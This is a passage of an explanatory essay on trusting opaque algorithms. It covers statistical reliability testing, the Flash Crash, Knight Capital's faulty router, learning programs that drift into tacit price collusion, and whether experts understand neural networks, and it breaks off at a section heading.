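If p is large, a long clean record would be a surprising piece of luck. To find the failure rate at which the chance of such luck is only 5 per cent, set

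(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

and take natural logarithms of both sides:

n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p. So np ≈ 3, and

p ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 runs without a failure, one can claim with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000.

| True failure rate | Chance of 3,000 clean runs |
|---|---|
| 1 in 500 | 0.25% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% |
| 1 in 3,000 | 37% |
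| 1 in 10,000 | 74% |

The "95 per cent" means that if the true failure rate were 1 in 1,000 or worse, a record this clean would occur at most one time in 20. It is not the probability that this system fails less often than 1 in 1,000, which also depends on what people knew about the system beforehand. A system with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would, on average, fail three times in its next 3,000 runs.

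The market-making program would take twelve years to complete 3,000 trading sessions. Counting events instead of sessions would overstate the evidence, because events from the same day in the same market are not independent. One session contains 117 million events, and if the program handled all of them correctly, the rule would seem to put its failure rate below 1 in 39 million. But if a fault appears only when prices collapse, a calm day does not test for it, however many quotes the program sends.

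### A billion hours

A failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would be disastrous for software that flies an aircraft. NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993) consider much stricter standards in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. If a system fails once in a billion hours, testers will wait, on average, a billion hours to see a failure, which is more than 114,000 years. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is no worse than this, they would need three billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years.

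Testers can divide the hours among several copies of the system, but three billion hours would take 34 years even with 10,000 copies running at once. Butler and Finelli point out that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies of such expensive systems.

They also examine two possible shortcuts. One is to fix faults as they appear and extrapolate from the improvement. In an experiment they cite, one program failed on 98 per cent of inputs after the first repair and on 0.08 per cent after the sixth. If the trend continued, 23 repairs would meet a standard of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. But by then the faults would be so rare that finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years.

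The other shortcut is to have three teams write the program separately and let the versions vote. The system then fails only if at least two versions fail on the same input. If each version fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of this is about 3p². With p at one in a million, that is three in a trillion. But different programmers tend to make mistakes in the same places. When John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, they found far more joint failures than they would expect if the versions failed independently.

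Long testing may not reveal that two versions of a system tend to fail together. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures were independent, both would fail together about once in three billion hours, but suppose they actually do so once in ten million. Testers who ran the system for 100 years would have a 92 per cent chance of seeing no joint failure. They might then assume independence and overestimate the system's reliability by a factor of more than 300.

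The limit depends on how quickly people can test a system. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a program receives one input a day and testers can try ten a second, testing it to even their strictest standard would take about 1.3 years. Testing alone would take far too long for flight control, which handles ten or more inputs a second. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, likewise argues that people can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, but probably not in all.

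A reliabilist can respond that reliability can come from formal proof as well as testing. This is a good reason to use several methods, but Butler and Finelli note that no experiment could establish which method works best at such low failure rates. People have to choose by extrapolating or by reasoning about the design.

### When conditions change

A system's record comes from particular conditions, which may change. Durán's example is Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments. It had some success in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its recommendations matched those of local doctors. Durán adds that IBM had exaggerated some of its claims, so the American record may also have been worse than it seemed.

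A record can mislead even if the system makes mistakes at the same rate as before. Suppose the face classifier is wrong about 5 per cent of criminals and 5 per cent of everyone else. In Wu and Zhang's collection, it would label about 694 criminals correctly and 56 other people wrongly, so 93 per cent of the people it labelled criminals would be criminals. In a town of 10,000 people with 100 criminals, it would label 95 criminals correctly and 495 other people wrongly, so only 16 per cent of the people it labelled criminals would be criminals.

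Durán replies that an algorithm may be only "locally" reliable, and that people must revise their judgement as evidence comes in. This is sensible, and people can detect some changes without insight into the mechanism. A trading firm could compare today's price movements with its records and pause the program if they are much larger than any before. But the firm has to think of measuring price movements, and it would not notice a change in something that nobody was recording.

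### Failures that have not happened yet

When critics object that a clean record may conceal a rare failure, reliabilists reply that a justified belief can be false. After 3,000 clean sessions, a trader has good reason to believe that tomorrow's session will go well, even though it might not.

That is a fair answer about what the trader should believe, but the trader also has to decide whether to run the program. Suppose it earns $1,000 in a good session and loses $10 million when it fails. After 3,000 sessions without a failure, the firm is $3 million richer. But if the failure rate is 1 in 1,000, which the record does not rule out, the program loses about $9,000 per session on average. If a failure cost only $100, the same record would be more than enough to justify running the program.

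Durán also looks for warning signs that people can find before a disaster. His example is the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine whose software faults exposed patients to radiation overdoses. Its makers had not tested the software thoroughly, its error messages were cryptic, and the machine had no independent safety mechanism to stop an overdose. An inspector could have noticed all of this while the machine still had a clean record, but only by studying how its makers had designed and tested it.

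### Which past cases resemble the next one?

Someone who relies on a record has to decide which past cases to count. Suppose the market maker has sent a million quotes, ten of them wrong. The price feed was late for 100 of those quotes, which included eight of the ten errors. If the feed is late now, the next quote belongs both to the group of all quotes, with an error rate of 1 in 100,000, and to the group of quotes sent when the feed was late, with an error rate of 8 in 100. Philosophers call this the generality problem, and reliabilists have not agreed on a solution.

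Knowing how a system works often helps people choose the right group of past cases to judge it by. For example, a record of simple quicksort sorting 3,000 shuffled lists quickly doesn't show that it can be slow on a list that is already in order, but people can work that out from the algorithm.

The reliabilist can reply that the necessary knowledge is often about the world outside the system. Durán discusses a neural network that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as low-risk. The rating was statistically accurate, but doctors assumed that all the patients received the same care, when care differed with a patient's background. If a hospital sent asthma patients home because of their low scores, those patients would lose the care on which the scores depended. A doctor who knew how the hospital treats asthma could foresee this without understanding the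 network. The reply fails for quicksort, because the relevant fact is about the algorithm itself.

### Asteroid trails and black holes

Astronomers have accepted results from a procedure that nobody could fully survey. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, by the philosophers Juliusz Doboszewski and Jamee Elder, describes a search for asteroids in the archive of the Hubble space telescope. In the images, 11,482 volunteers identified 1,488 asteroid trails. Researchers used these to train a neural network, which then found 2,487 possible new trails in the full archive. The researchers examined them and confirmed 1,701.

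Nobody needed to know how the network recognised a trail, because astronomers could look at the picture and judge for themselves. Nearly a third of the network's finds went unconfirmed, so its record alone would have been a poor reason to believe in any particular trail.

The Event Horizon Telescope, a worldwide network of radio telescopes, raises a harder problem. It receives only a small part of the information needed for a picture of a black hole, so algorithms have to fill the gaps. For the published images, the scientists compared several algorithms and trusted the ring, which appeared with different methods and settings, but not the positions of bright spots, which varied. None of these algorithms used machine learning, and Doboszewski and Elder do not consider them worryingly opaque. But the telescope collects data faster than scientists can analyse it, and an image released in 2024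 used observations from 2018. Neural networks could speed up the analysis.

The two philosophers set conditions for trusting such networks. Developers should train a network on a wide range of physically reasonable possibilities and keep track of any bias they introduce. They should test it on cases where the answers are already known by other means. Where the answers are not yet known, its results should agree with those of independent methods.

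A study of simulated universes illustrates the need for varied training data. Networks learned to estimate a universe's matter density to within about 10 per cent from a single galaxy. But networks trained on one family of simulations failed on galaxies from another.

Doboszewski and Elder find a more troubling opacity in the ordinary physics simulations that scientists use to interpret Sagittarius A*, the black hole at the centre of our galaxy. The scientists compared these simulations with eleven facts from observation. Six of the more exploratory simulations matched all eleven at first, but each failed at least one test when run for longer. This record of failures shows that something is wrong, but the scientists cannot tell whether the physics, a measurement or the numerical method is at fault.

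They conclude that scientists can trust opaque methods they can't explain, as long as these conditions hold. They see little reason to insist on explainable machine learning in black-hole imaging. They describe this view as close to computational reliabilism, with caveats that depend on context. For example, they would not rely on algorithm-supplied details finer than the telescopes can resolve, because no independent method can check them. They also note that a mistake about a black hole is unlikely to hurt anyone, which makes astronomy an easier case than medicine or criminal justice.

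### What a record is good for

A good record is most useful for deciding whether to accept an output. It lets people rely on results they cannot check, as long as the new case resembles the old ones and the record is long enough for what is at stake. It is also a sound basis for predicting the system's usual behaviour, including how often it is likely to fail.

A good record supports a forecast about a single run, such as "this session will probably go well". It isn't enough to predict which quotes the program will send at 10:03:17, or to rule out a failure, since even a million clean runs are consistent with a failure rate of 3 in a million.

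After a failure, the record shows how unusual it was but not why it happened. If failures have become more frequent, an operator has reason to watch the program more closely or switch it off before the next session. But to intervene in time during a session, she has to see what the program is doing.

A record also affects who should be held responsible for a loss. A manager who relied on twelve clean years was more careful than one who relied on a single good week. But if she knew that the program had never traded in a falling market, those twelve years are a poor excuse for leaving it running during a crash.

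## Trading algorithms: do known rules predict joint behaviour?

A firm's records show how its trading program behaved in past market conditions. What happens in the next session also depends on other firms' programs, which react to its orders just as it reacts to theirs. People can therefore understand each program separately and still misjudge what the programs will do together. Sometimes this mistake is careless, because one line of algebra is enough to work out the joint behaviour from the rules. Predicting it is much harder in a busy market, where thousands of traders take part and few know anyone else's rules.

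### A book about flies for $23.7 million

In the spring of 2011, a researcher in Michael Eisen's biology laboratory tried to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book from 1992, on Amazon. Used copies started at $35.54, but the two new copies cost more than $1.7 million each. In *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, Eisen (2011) describes checking the page repeatedly until he worked out how the two sellers, profnath and bordeebook, were setting their prices. Once a day, profnath reset its price to just below bordeebook's, and some hours later bordeebook reset its own to well above profnath's.

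profnath's price = 0.9983 × bordeebook's price

bordeebook's price = 1.270589 × profnath's price

Both rules make some commercial sense. The first keeps profnath's copy the cheapest by a tiny margin. Eisen guesses that bordeebook, which used the second, did not own the book. It had an excellent reputation with customers, so it could hope that somebody would pay extra to buy from it. It would then have to get a copy from profnath, and the extra 27 per cent would cover the cost.

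Either rule is harmless if the other price stands still. With bordeebook's price fixed at $100, profnath would go to $99.83 and stay there. With profnath's fixed at $100, bordeebook would go to $127.06 and stay there. But when each program follows the other, a full round multiplies the price by both numbers:

0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.2684

A starting price P becomes P × 1.2684ⁿ after n rounds. A price of $100 reaches about $1,080 after ten rounds and $14.6 million after fifty.

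On the second day of watching, bordeebook's copy cost $3,536,675.57. From there, the formula (with the multiplier to six decimal places) gives about $23,698,700 after eight more rounds. The price peaked on 18 April at $23,698,655.93, within $50 of that figure. The next day profnath's copy cost $106.23, and bordeebook's soon fell to $134.97, again 1.270589 times profnath's price. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011) credits profnath with noticing the runaway price.

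Eisen had seen neither program, but he worked out both rules from a few days of prices and used them to predict the rest of the run. The sellers were in a worse position, although each could look up its own rule, because apparently neither had checked what the other was doing or looked at its own prices for some time. They didn't know how the two rules worked together, though finding out would have taken almost no effort.

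Preventing the absurd price didn't require that knowledge either. Eisen points out that the programs had no "sanity check". If profnath's program had capped its price at $200, bordeebook's rule would have kept its own price at or below $254.12.

### Selling by volume on 6 May 2010

The stock market crash of 6 May 2010, known as the Flash Crash, also began with a rule that fits in one sentence. American investors were nervous about Greek debt that day. Buy orders for the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 share index, had shrunk from nearly $6 billion in the morning to $2.65 billion by 2:30 p.m. Large shareholders can sell E-minis to protect themselves against a fall in share prices. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 of them, worth about $4.1 billion.

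The staffs of the CFTC and SEC, the American regulators for futures and for shares, published the official account, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), which does not name the seller. Can Turtles Fly's blog post *Flash Crash report released* (2010) reprints much of the official summary and includes a New York Times article in which officials identify the seller as Waddell & Reed.

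The program aimed to sell, each minute,

0.09 × the number of contracts traded in the previous minute

and took no account of price or time. The idea behind such a rule is easy to see. A seller who supplies only 9 per cent of the trading should not swamp the market, and if trading dries up, the program slows down. This reasoning assumes that heavy trading means there are plenty of people who want to buy.

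High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell very fast and rarely hold anything for long, were probably among the first buyers. They built up a holding of about 3,300 contracts and then set out to reduce it. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 more contracts than they bought, but traded nearly 140,000 in total. The selling rule counted all of these trades. At nine per cent of volume, these trades alone allowed the program to sell over 12,000 more contracts while the fast traders were reducing their own holdings.

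The price fell by about 3 per cent in those four minutes. Then the fast traders began passing contracts to one another, which the regulators compared to hot potato. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. By then the waiting buy orders had shrunk to $58 million, less than 1 per cent of the morning's level, and the price fell another 1.7 per cent in 15 seconds.

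At 2:45:28 the exchange's computer stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues explain in *The Flash Crash* that this safeguard pauses trading when a chain of automatic sell orders would push the price outside a permitted range, which for the E-mini was six index points (a little over half a per cent) in either direction. During the pause, traders could enter, change and cancel orders, but no trades took place. An auction then set a new starting price, as at the start of each trading day. Buyers came back, and the price soon started to recover. The selling program kept going until about 2:51 and sold its last 40,000 or so contracts after the price had reached its lowest point.

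Individual shares then had a second crisis. Many firms had set their trading systems to pause if prices moved too far, so that people could check whether the data were wrong or the firm was taking too much risk. When the systems paused, buyers disappeared. Some firms went back to trading by hand but could not keep up with nearly ten times the usual volume. Market makers often keep offers in the system at prices nobody expects to use, such as a penny or $100,000, because they must quote at all times. With no other offers left, some orders traded at those prices. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 per cent away from their 2:40 levels.

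The fund company could have described its selling rule accurately, and each fast trader presumably knew how its own program limited its holdings, but none of them could see the whole market. According to Kirilenko and colleagues, everyone trading E-minis could see every completed trade and the orders waiting at the ten best buy prices and ten best sell prices, but not who was behind those trades and orders. A contract passing repeatedly between the same few firms would therefore have looked much like heavy trading among many firms.

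### Five months to explain twenty minutes

The regulators had legal powers and records that no trader had, but they still took almost five months to publish a final report on what had happened. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* lists a preliminary report on 18 May and the final one on 30 September. For the first report, according to Euromoney's *FX comment*, the SEC collected data on more than 19 billion shares traded on 6 May and each exchange's best prices for over 7,800 securities in every millisecond. A 6.5-hour trading day has 23.4 million milliseconds, so the data could include more than 180 billion pairs of prices for each exchange.

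The investigators could see from the trades that many firms had stopped buying shares, but they had to interview the firms to find out why. Some had feared that a catastrophe had happened and they had not yet heard about it. A log of orders would not record this fear, even though it affected how soon people switched their systems back on.

Kirilenko and colleagues had records of every completed E-mini trade on the day of the crash and the three days before, including the accounts on both sides. They sorted more than 15,000 accounts by their trading on the earlier days or on the day itself, and classed 16 as high-frequency traders because they were very active and bought and sold all day without building up large holdings. Together, these 16 accounts never held more than about 4,000 contracts, on the day of the crash or before it. Another group of less active intermediaries never held more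 than 1,500.

The researchers then compared changes in holdings with changes in price, second by second. For the high-frequency traders, whom many people blamed for the crash, the relationship was the same during the crash as on the three ordinary days, while for the less active intermediaries it changed. Someone who had studied this relationship for the high-frequency traders from Monday to Wednesday could have described it correctly for Thursday as well, and still not have expected the crash.

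Successive drafts of the study give quite different impressions of who was at fault. In 2011, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders did not trigger the crash but made it worse by how they responded to the selling. In a 2014 draft, they wrote that these traders "did not cause the Flash Crash, but contributed to it" by demanding to trade immediately, ahead of slower traders. In the abstract of the later version, they reported only that the high-frequency traders' trading pattern did not change. These positions are compatible, since traders can make a crash worse by doing what they normally do.

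Others doubted that the big seller deserved so much attention. Euromoney's *Securities trading* reported that the official findings did not convince everyone in the business. In *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) saw "no one culprit" in them. The data company Nanex argued that the fund's program had never sent orders that would trade immediately at the price on offer. Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen, whose work Kirilenko and colleagues cite, found that half of its orders were of that kind. Another group's measurements showed that trading was abnormal hours before the crash.

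The regulators' figures give evidence both for and against blaming the program for the crash. Between 2:32 and 2:45, investors reducing their holdings, rather than trading in and out, sold more than 80,000 contracts net, while investors increasing theirs bought about 50,000. The program accounted for 35,000 of the sales. Without it, there would have been about 45,000 sales against 50,000 purchases, and perhaps no crash. But the program sold the rest of its contracts even faster while the price was rising, so heavy selling under this rule can't have been enough on its own to cause the crash.

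A better trace would settle the disagreement about which orders the program sent, but it could not show what the other traders would have done if the program had never started, because that afternoon happened only once, with the program running. Answering that requires a theory of how traders respond to prices, and people who read the same trace can hold different theories.

The official reconstruction is also not fully independent of the academic one. Kirilenko and colleagues mention that the regulators drew on an early version of their analysis, which partly explains why the two accounts agree.

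### Knight Capital: seven servers out of eight

The loss at Knight Capital on 1 August 2012 started inside a single firm. Knight was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. Its SMARS router split customers' large "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders for the exchanges. This is much like the order-splitting loop, which stops because it subtracts every lot from the amount left.

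The SEC's order against the firm, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), describes how the router lost its equivalent of that subtraction. An old function called Power Peg counted the shares traded and stopped when the parent order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code in place. In 2005, programmers moved the counting to an earlier stage of the router, and nobody tested whether Power Peg still worked. It no longer did, but this had no effect while Power Peg was switched off.

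In July 2012, Knight prepared for a new service on the New York Stock Exchange. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg. It reused a flag (a yes-or-no marker on each order) that had once switched Power Peg on. From 27 July, staff installed the new code in stages on the router's eight servers. A technician missed one server, and Knight did not require a second person to check the work.

When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers read the flag correctly. On the eighth server, the flag activated Power Peg, which sent child orders without stopping. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the parent orders were complete, but the router never received that information. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades. Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies and sold about $3.15 billion in 74 others, and it lost more than $460 million closing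 these positions.

An engineer at Knight could have correctly explained how the router was meant to work, and the explanation would have been true of seven of the eight servers. But the firm lacked structural transparency, Creel's term for knowing how the code carries out the algorithm. Nobody there knew which code was on the eighth server or that the old function could no longer count. Anyone could have found the discrepancy by comparing the files on the servers, without understanding anything about shares.

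Knight also had evidence of the fault before any harm was done. Starting at 8:01 a.m., before the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent 97 emails to a group of staff with the error "Power Peg disabled". But Knight had not designed these emails as warnings, and staff did not usually read them. Presumably few recipients would have known what Power Peg was, since the firm had stopped using it nine years earlier.

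Then the staff tried to fix the problem while the router was still trading. They reasonably suspected the new code, since it was the most recent change, and removed it from the seven servers where it was working. The flag then activated Power Peg on those servers too, so the staff's misunderstanding of the design made the losses worse. They would have done better to disconnect the router before looking for the cause, but Knight had no procedure for deciding when to do so.

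Knight's mistake also affected the prices that other firms' programs had to respond to. In 37 of the shares, the price moved by more than 10 per cent while Knight accounted for over half of the trading. Even fully knowing Knight's intended strategy would have misled those firms.

### What traders understand about their own programs

Social scientists have studied how trading firms cope on ordinary days. For *The Virtue of Simplicity* (2020), Kristian Bondo Hansen interviewed quants, the specialists who build mathematical trading models, about their use of machine learning. The quants tried to make a model no more complex than it had to be, partly so that they could keep some control over it and interpret what it did. So they treated theoretical transparency as something to preserve while building a model, because it is hard to get back later.

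Other firms accept a model they cannot interpret and try to make sense of it as they use it. Christian Borch and Bo Hee Min (2022), in *Toward a Sociology of Machine Learning Explainability*, studied a firm that traded on the predictions of a deep neural network. To explain those predictions, its staff partly described the system in human terms and partly adapted their own thinking to the machine. Borch and Min compare the relationship to companionship between species. A person may come to know a dog's habits very well in this way, but such familiarity is weak evidence that the traders' explanations were correct.

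A trader who understands her own program perfectly still has only a small part of what she needs to predict the market. Firms keep their programs secret from one another, but they often watch the same signals. In *Trading at the Speed of Light* (2021), the sociologist Donald MacKenzie describes how high-frequency traders in shares follow the price of index futures such as the E-mini, which tends to move a fraction of a second before share prices do. Two firms that have never shared any code may therefore sell at the same moment for the same reason. This overlap makes a rival's program easier to guess in outline, but it also makes the combined effect on prices more severe.

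### Programs that learn not to compete

A program that learns from its results raises another difficulty because its designer did not write the rule it ends up following. Economists worry that several such programs could learn to keep prices high without anyone telling them to.

Suppose two market makers choose each minute between a wide gap and a narrow gap between their buying and selling prices. A wide gap earns more per trade, but customers go to whoever offers the narrower one. These are invented profits per minute:

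| | Other quotes wide | Other quotes narrow |
|---|---|---|
| Quoting wide earns | $6 | $1 |
| Quoting narrow earns | $8 | $4 |

In a single minute, narrow is better whatever the other does. If both reason this way, each earns $4, and customers get a good price. But suppose each follows the rule "quote wide until the other quotes narrow, then quote narrow for ever". Breaking ranks now earns $2 extra once and costs $2 in every later minute. If a trader values each minute's profit at δ times the profit of the minute before, staying wide pays when

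6/(1 − δ) ≥ 8 + 4δ/(1 − δ)

which simplifies to δ ≥ ½. Traders who care about the future at least this much can keep the gap wide without ever speaking to each other.

Human traders could learn to keep prices high together by reasoning, but simple learning programs can do it by trial and error, as Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari and colleagues (2020) showed in simulations in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. The programs set prices for competing products. Each kept a score for every price in every situation and adjusted it after seeing the profit. They had no instruction to cooperate and could communicate only through their prices, yet they settled on prices above the competitive level. To find out why, the researchers forced one program to cut its price. The others cut theirs too, and then all of them gradually returned to high prices, a pattern that resembles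 punishment followed by forgiveness.

Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji studied this question in simulated financial markets in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025). The traders were programs that all had private information about an asset's value. If they all traded on it aggressively, the price would adjust quickly and leave little profit. The programs learned to trade less aggressively and earned more than competing traders would, without agreement, communication or intent.

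Dou and colleagues identified two ways in which this happens. One resembles the threat of punishment in the example above. The other, which they call artificial stupidity, comes from a flaw in the learning. Suppose a program has given aggressive trading a score of 5 and cautious trading a score of 4, and moves a score one tenth of the way towards each new result. It trades aggressively, has bad luck and loses 16. The score for aggressive trading becomes

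5 + 0.1 × (−16 − 5) = 2.9

The program now rates the cautious option higher. If it rarely tries the aggressive option again, it will not gather enough results to show that the loss was bad luck. Several programs with the same flaw can all become cautious, and their profits then look like the result of a deal.

The learning rule contains nothing about collusion. A record of the trades may not help much either, because wide gaps and cautious trading can also have innocent causes. Calvano and colleagues learned more by interfering with a program and watching the response, which is easy in a simulation but much harder in a live market with real money.

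The simulations differ greatly from a real exchange. They involve few traders, and the programs of Calvano and colleagues trained for hundreds of thousands of rounds under conditions that hardly changed. In a real market, new firms can enter and undercut the rest. There is, however, some evidence from real markets outside finance. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark and colleagues (2024) studied German petrol stations. Where two stations had a local market to themselves, profit margins rose only if both seemed to have adopted pricing software. This finding depends on the researchers' inference about which stations had adopted it, which they based on changes in how the stations set prices.

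In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in *Financial Stability in Focus: Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System* that trading models might learn that turmoil is profitable and act to make it more likely. It also raised the possibility of collusion that the people in charge neither intended nor knew about. The committee did not claim to have caught a program doing either.

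### Limits that work without an explanation

Regulators must require protection against a run before anyone understands it. The exchange's safeguard stopped the fall in the E-mini within seconds, but explaining the fall took nearly five months. The computer that imposed the pause only had to compare prices with a fixed range, and had no information about Greek debt, the fund's selling rule or the hot-potato trading.

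The SEC's market access rule, adopted in November 2010, applies a similar approach to each broker. Brokers must have controls reasonably designed to block orders that are obviously wrong in price or size, that look like duplicates, or that would take a customer or the firm past a credit or capital limit. Each broker's chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply. The SEC first enforced the rule in the Knight case. According to the SEC (2013), Knight agreed to pay $12 million without admitting or denying the findings.

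The SEC suggested one control that would have suited Knight's router very well, which was to compare the orders leaving it with those that had entered. For a parent order of 250 shares, the check needs only this:

```
if shares sent > 250: stop sending
```

A share limit checked at the router's exit would work whether the fault lay in Power Peg, the new code or something nobody had thought of. A programmer can prove once that the few lines enforcing the limit are correct, without proving anything about the rest of the router. The check has to count the shares itself, because a count supplied by the faulty part might also be wrong.

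A limit must also be connected to something that can block orders. Knight had a $2 million limit on the account for trades that its systems could not match to a customer's order, but the limit had no such connection. The unwanted positions came to more than 3,000 times that amount. If they had built up evenly over the 45 minutes, the account would have passed its limit in less than a second. Knight's main monitoring screen did not display the limits, so whoever was watching had to know them, and the screen lagged on busy days. Senior staff saw a large position growing after the market opened, but they could not quickly tell where it came from.

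European Union rules that took effect in 2018 also require firms that trade by algorithm to have a "kill functionality", which lets them cancel all their outstanding orders at once in an emergency. A firm can use it without first finding the cause. Stopping is usually the less expensive choice. Knight lost an average of about $10 million for each minute that its router kept trading, and leaving the market for a few minutes by mistake would have cost it far less.

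Stopping a system can harm other people. On 6 May, each firm that paused its share-trading system was being careful, but together they left the market without buyers. In *Systemic Failures and Organizational Risk Management in Algorithmic Trading* (2022), Min and Borch draw on interviews with traders and fieldwork at a trading firm to argue that practices that make a single firm more reliable can, under some conditions, make the market less stable.

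When trading firms pause separately, they withdraw their offers while other people's sell orders keep arriving. The pause in E-mini futures during the 2010 flash crash avoided this because it applied to everyone at once and still let people enter new orders. After the crash, the SEC introduced trading halts for individual stocks in the S&P 500. Whoever sets such limits does not have to follow the trading step by step, but needs a good idea of what traders do when a market stops.

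### Where the comparison with a gas fails

Engineers can ignore the individual molecules in a gas because there are many of them, they depend on each other only weakly, they do not respond to forecasts, and people care only about totals. All four conditions can fail in a market.

The Amazon case had only two parts. The E-mini market had over 15,000 accounts, but about 15 high-frequency accounts did 34 per cent of the trading on the three days before the crash. A decision by one of those firms can change the total in a way that no single molecule can.

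Joint behaviour is even harder to predict when traders' decisions depend on one another. If 15,000 traders each bought or sold five contracts at random, total purchases and sales would differ by about 5 × √15,000, or roughly 600 contracts. On 6 May, the gap between investors' sales and purchases reached 30,000 contracts in 13 minutes, about fifty times as much, as investors reacted to the same news and falling prices.

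The overall damage that afternoon was fairly modest. The main indices ended the day about 3 per cent down, and over 98 per cent of the shares traded between 2:40 and 3:00 sold within 10 per cent of their earlier price. But an investor whose shares sold for half their value would have had to bear the loss, because the exchanges cancelled only trades that were at least 60 per cent away from the earlier price.

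Traders also act on what they learn about the market, which can make a pattern stop holding. Once Eisen and his friends could predict the two booksellers' prices, they began to discuss how to take advantage of them. If someone published a reliable forecast that a share would rise on Friday afternoon, people would buy it that morning and the price would rise early.

Whatever traders believe, every contract one person sells is bought by someone else. The fast traders and the smaller intermediaries together never held more than 6,000 contracts, so at least 69,000 of the fund's 75,000 had to end up with other people. Someone who knew those limits could have predicted that the program would need many other buyers and might have to push the price down to attract them, but not that the price would reach its lowest point at 2:45 or that a five-second pause would be long enough.

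## Neural networks: is knowing the training method knowing how they work?

The trading firm that Borch and Min studied knew how it had trained its neural network, but its staff had to guess why the network made its predictions. Scientists disagree about whether people in that position understand their system.

Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel (2026), in *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks*, argue that experts understand neural networks because people designed and built them. Experts know how the parts connect, what the network is for and which function they want it to approximate. They see nothing special about networks sometimes behaving in ways that nobody predicts, since all computational systems do. They call talk of mysterious black boxes "inappropriate at best and malicious at worst", because it helps companies sell AI.

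Many of the people who build networks disagree. The Algorithmic Bridge, a blog about AI, collected earlier statements from researchers at leading laboratories. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "we don't understand how neural networks work", and Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, thought people might understand 3 per cent of it, though he did not specify what the percentage referred to.

Both sides can be right, because they are mostly talking about different things.

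### Training, arithmetic and method

A neural network turns numbers into other numbers through layers of simple arithmetic. The invented network below takes two inputs, one from price feed A and one from price feed B. Each input is 1 if its feed shows a rise and 0 if it doesn't.

h₁ = max(0, A + B)

h₂ = max(0, A + B − 1)

output = h₁ − 2h₂

| A | B | h₁ | h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
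| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The table traces every possible run in full. It also shows that the network reports whether the feeds disagree. Disagreement does not appear in any line of the arithmetic, and if there were billions of numbers instead of these few, nobody could work out the method by reading them.

The fixed numbers in the formulas, such as the 2 in front of h₂, are the network's parameters, most of which are called weights. In a real network a training program sets them. It gives the network examples, measures the error and changes each weight a little:

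new weight = old weight − η × slope

The slope is how fast the error grows as that weight increases, and η sets the size of the step. The person who writes this rule doesn't need to have thought about price feeds. With different labels on the examples, the same rule could produce a network that reports agreement.

| | What it is | What people know about it in a large network |
|---|---|---|
| Training procedure | The rule that adjusts the weights, with the examples and the goal | People wrote the rule and can read it |
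| Arithmetic of one run | Every multiplication and addition for one input | People can record it |
| Learned algorithm | The method that the weights carry out | People have to discover it, and mostly haven't |

A large language model is a neural network trained mainly to predict the next token, a word or part of a word. In *Do we understand how neural networks work?*, the blogger SE Gyges says that people understand the mathematics, the training and the goal of such a model, but not the result. Nobody can read the training code and work out what poem the model will write about bees. He says that the model is "just statistics" in the same way that rivers are just water.

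Guest and colleagues are therefore right about the first two rows of the table, and it is wrong to say flatly that nobody knows how networks work. But their comparison with pendulums and databases overlooks that those systems have a kind of description that nobody has written for a large trained network. A physicist who cannot predict a complicated pendulum for long still has an equation whose terms stand for angles, lengths and gravity, and an engineer surprised by a database can read the search procedure a programmer wrote. The lack of such a description for the network would remain a difficulty even if every output were easy to predict.

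### A complete record that explains little

A dense language model uses all of its parameters for every token. With 100 billion parameters, each taking part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, the model performs about 200 billion operations per token. A person checking one operation per second would need more than 6,300 years to check the operations for a single token.

Still, the model's run is easier to record than the market maker's in one respect, because it can be repeated. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* explains that researchers can read out every parameter and record the activation, or output, of every component as the model responds. They don't have to store all of this, because anyone who keeps the weights, the prompt and the random choices can run the model again and inspect any step. The results may differ very slightly if the chips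 add rounded numbers in a different order. The market maker's run depended on other traders, so nobody could repeat it from the program alone.

The market maker quoted 49.94 because it held 200 shares and its rule subtracts a cent for every hundred. If a language model chooses "clover" in a poem about bees, we can find the exact numbers that led to that word and the rule for each step, which is to multiply or add. A designer can therefore know how the network was built and have a complete trace of its run, but still lack the intermediate description that would normally explain the choice.

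A researcher who works out how one neural network does a task may have to start again with the next network. Physicists, by contrast, can describe any glass of water by its temperature without tracking the molecules.

### Søgaard and Boge divide the question

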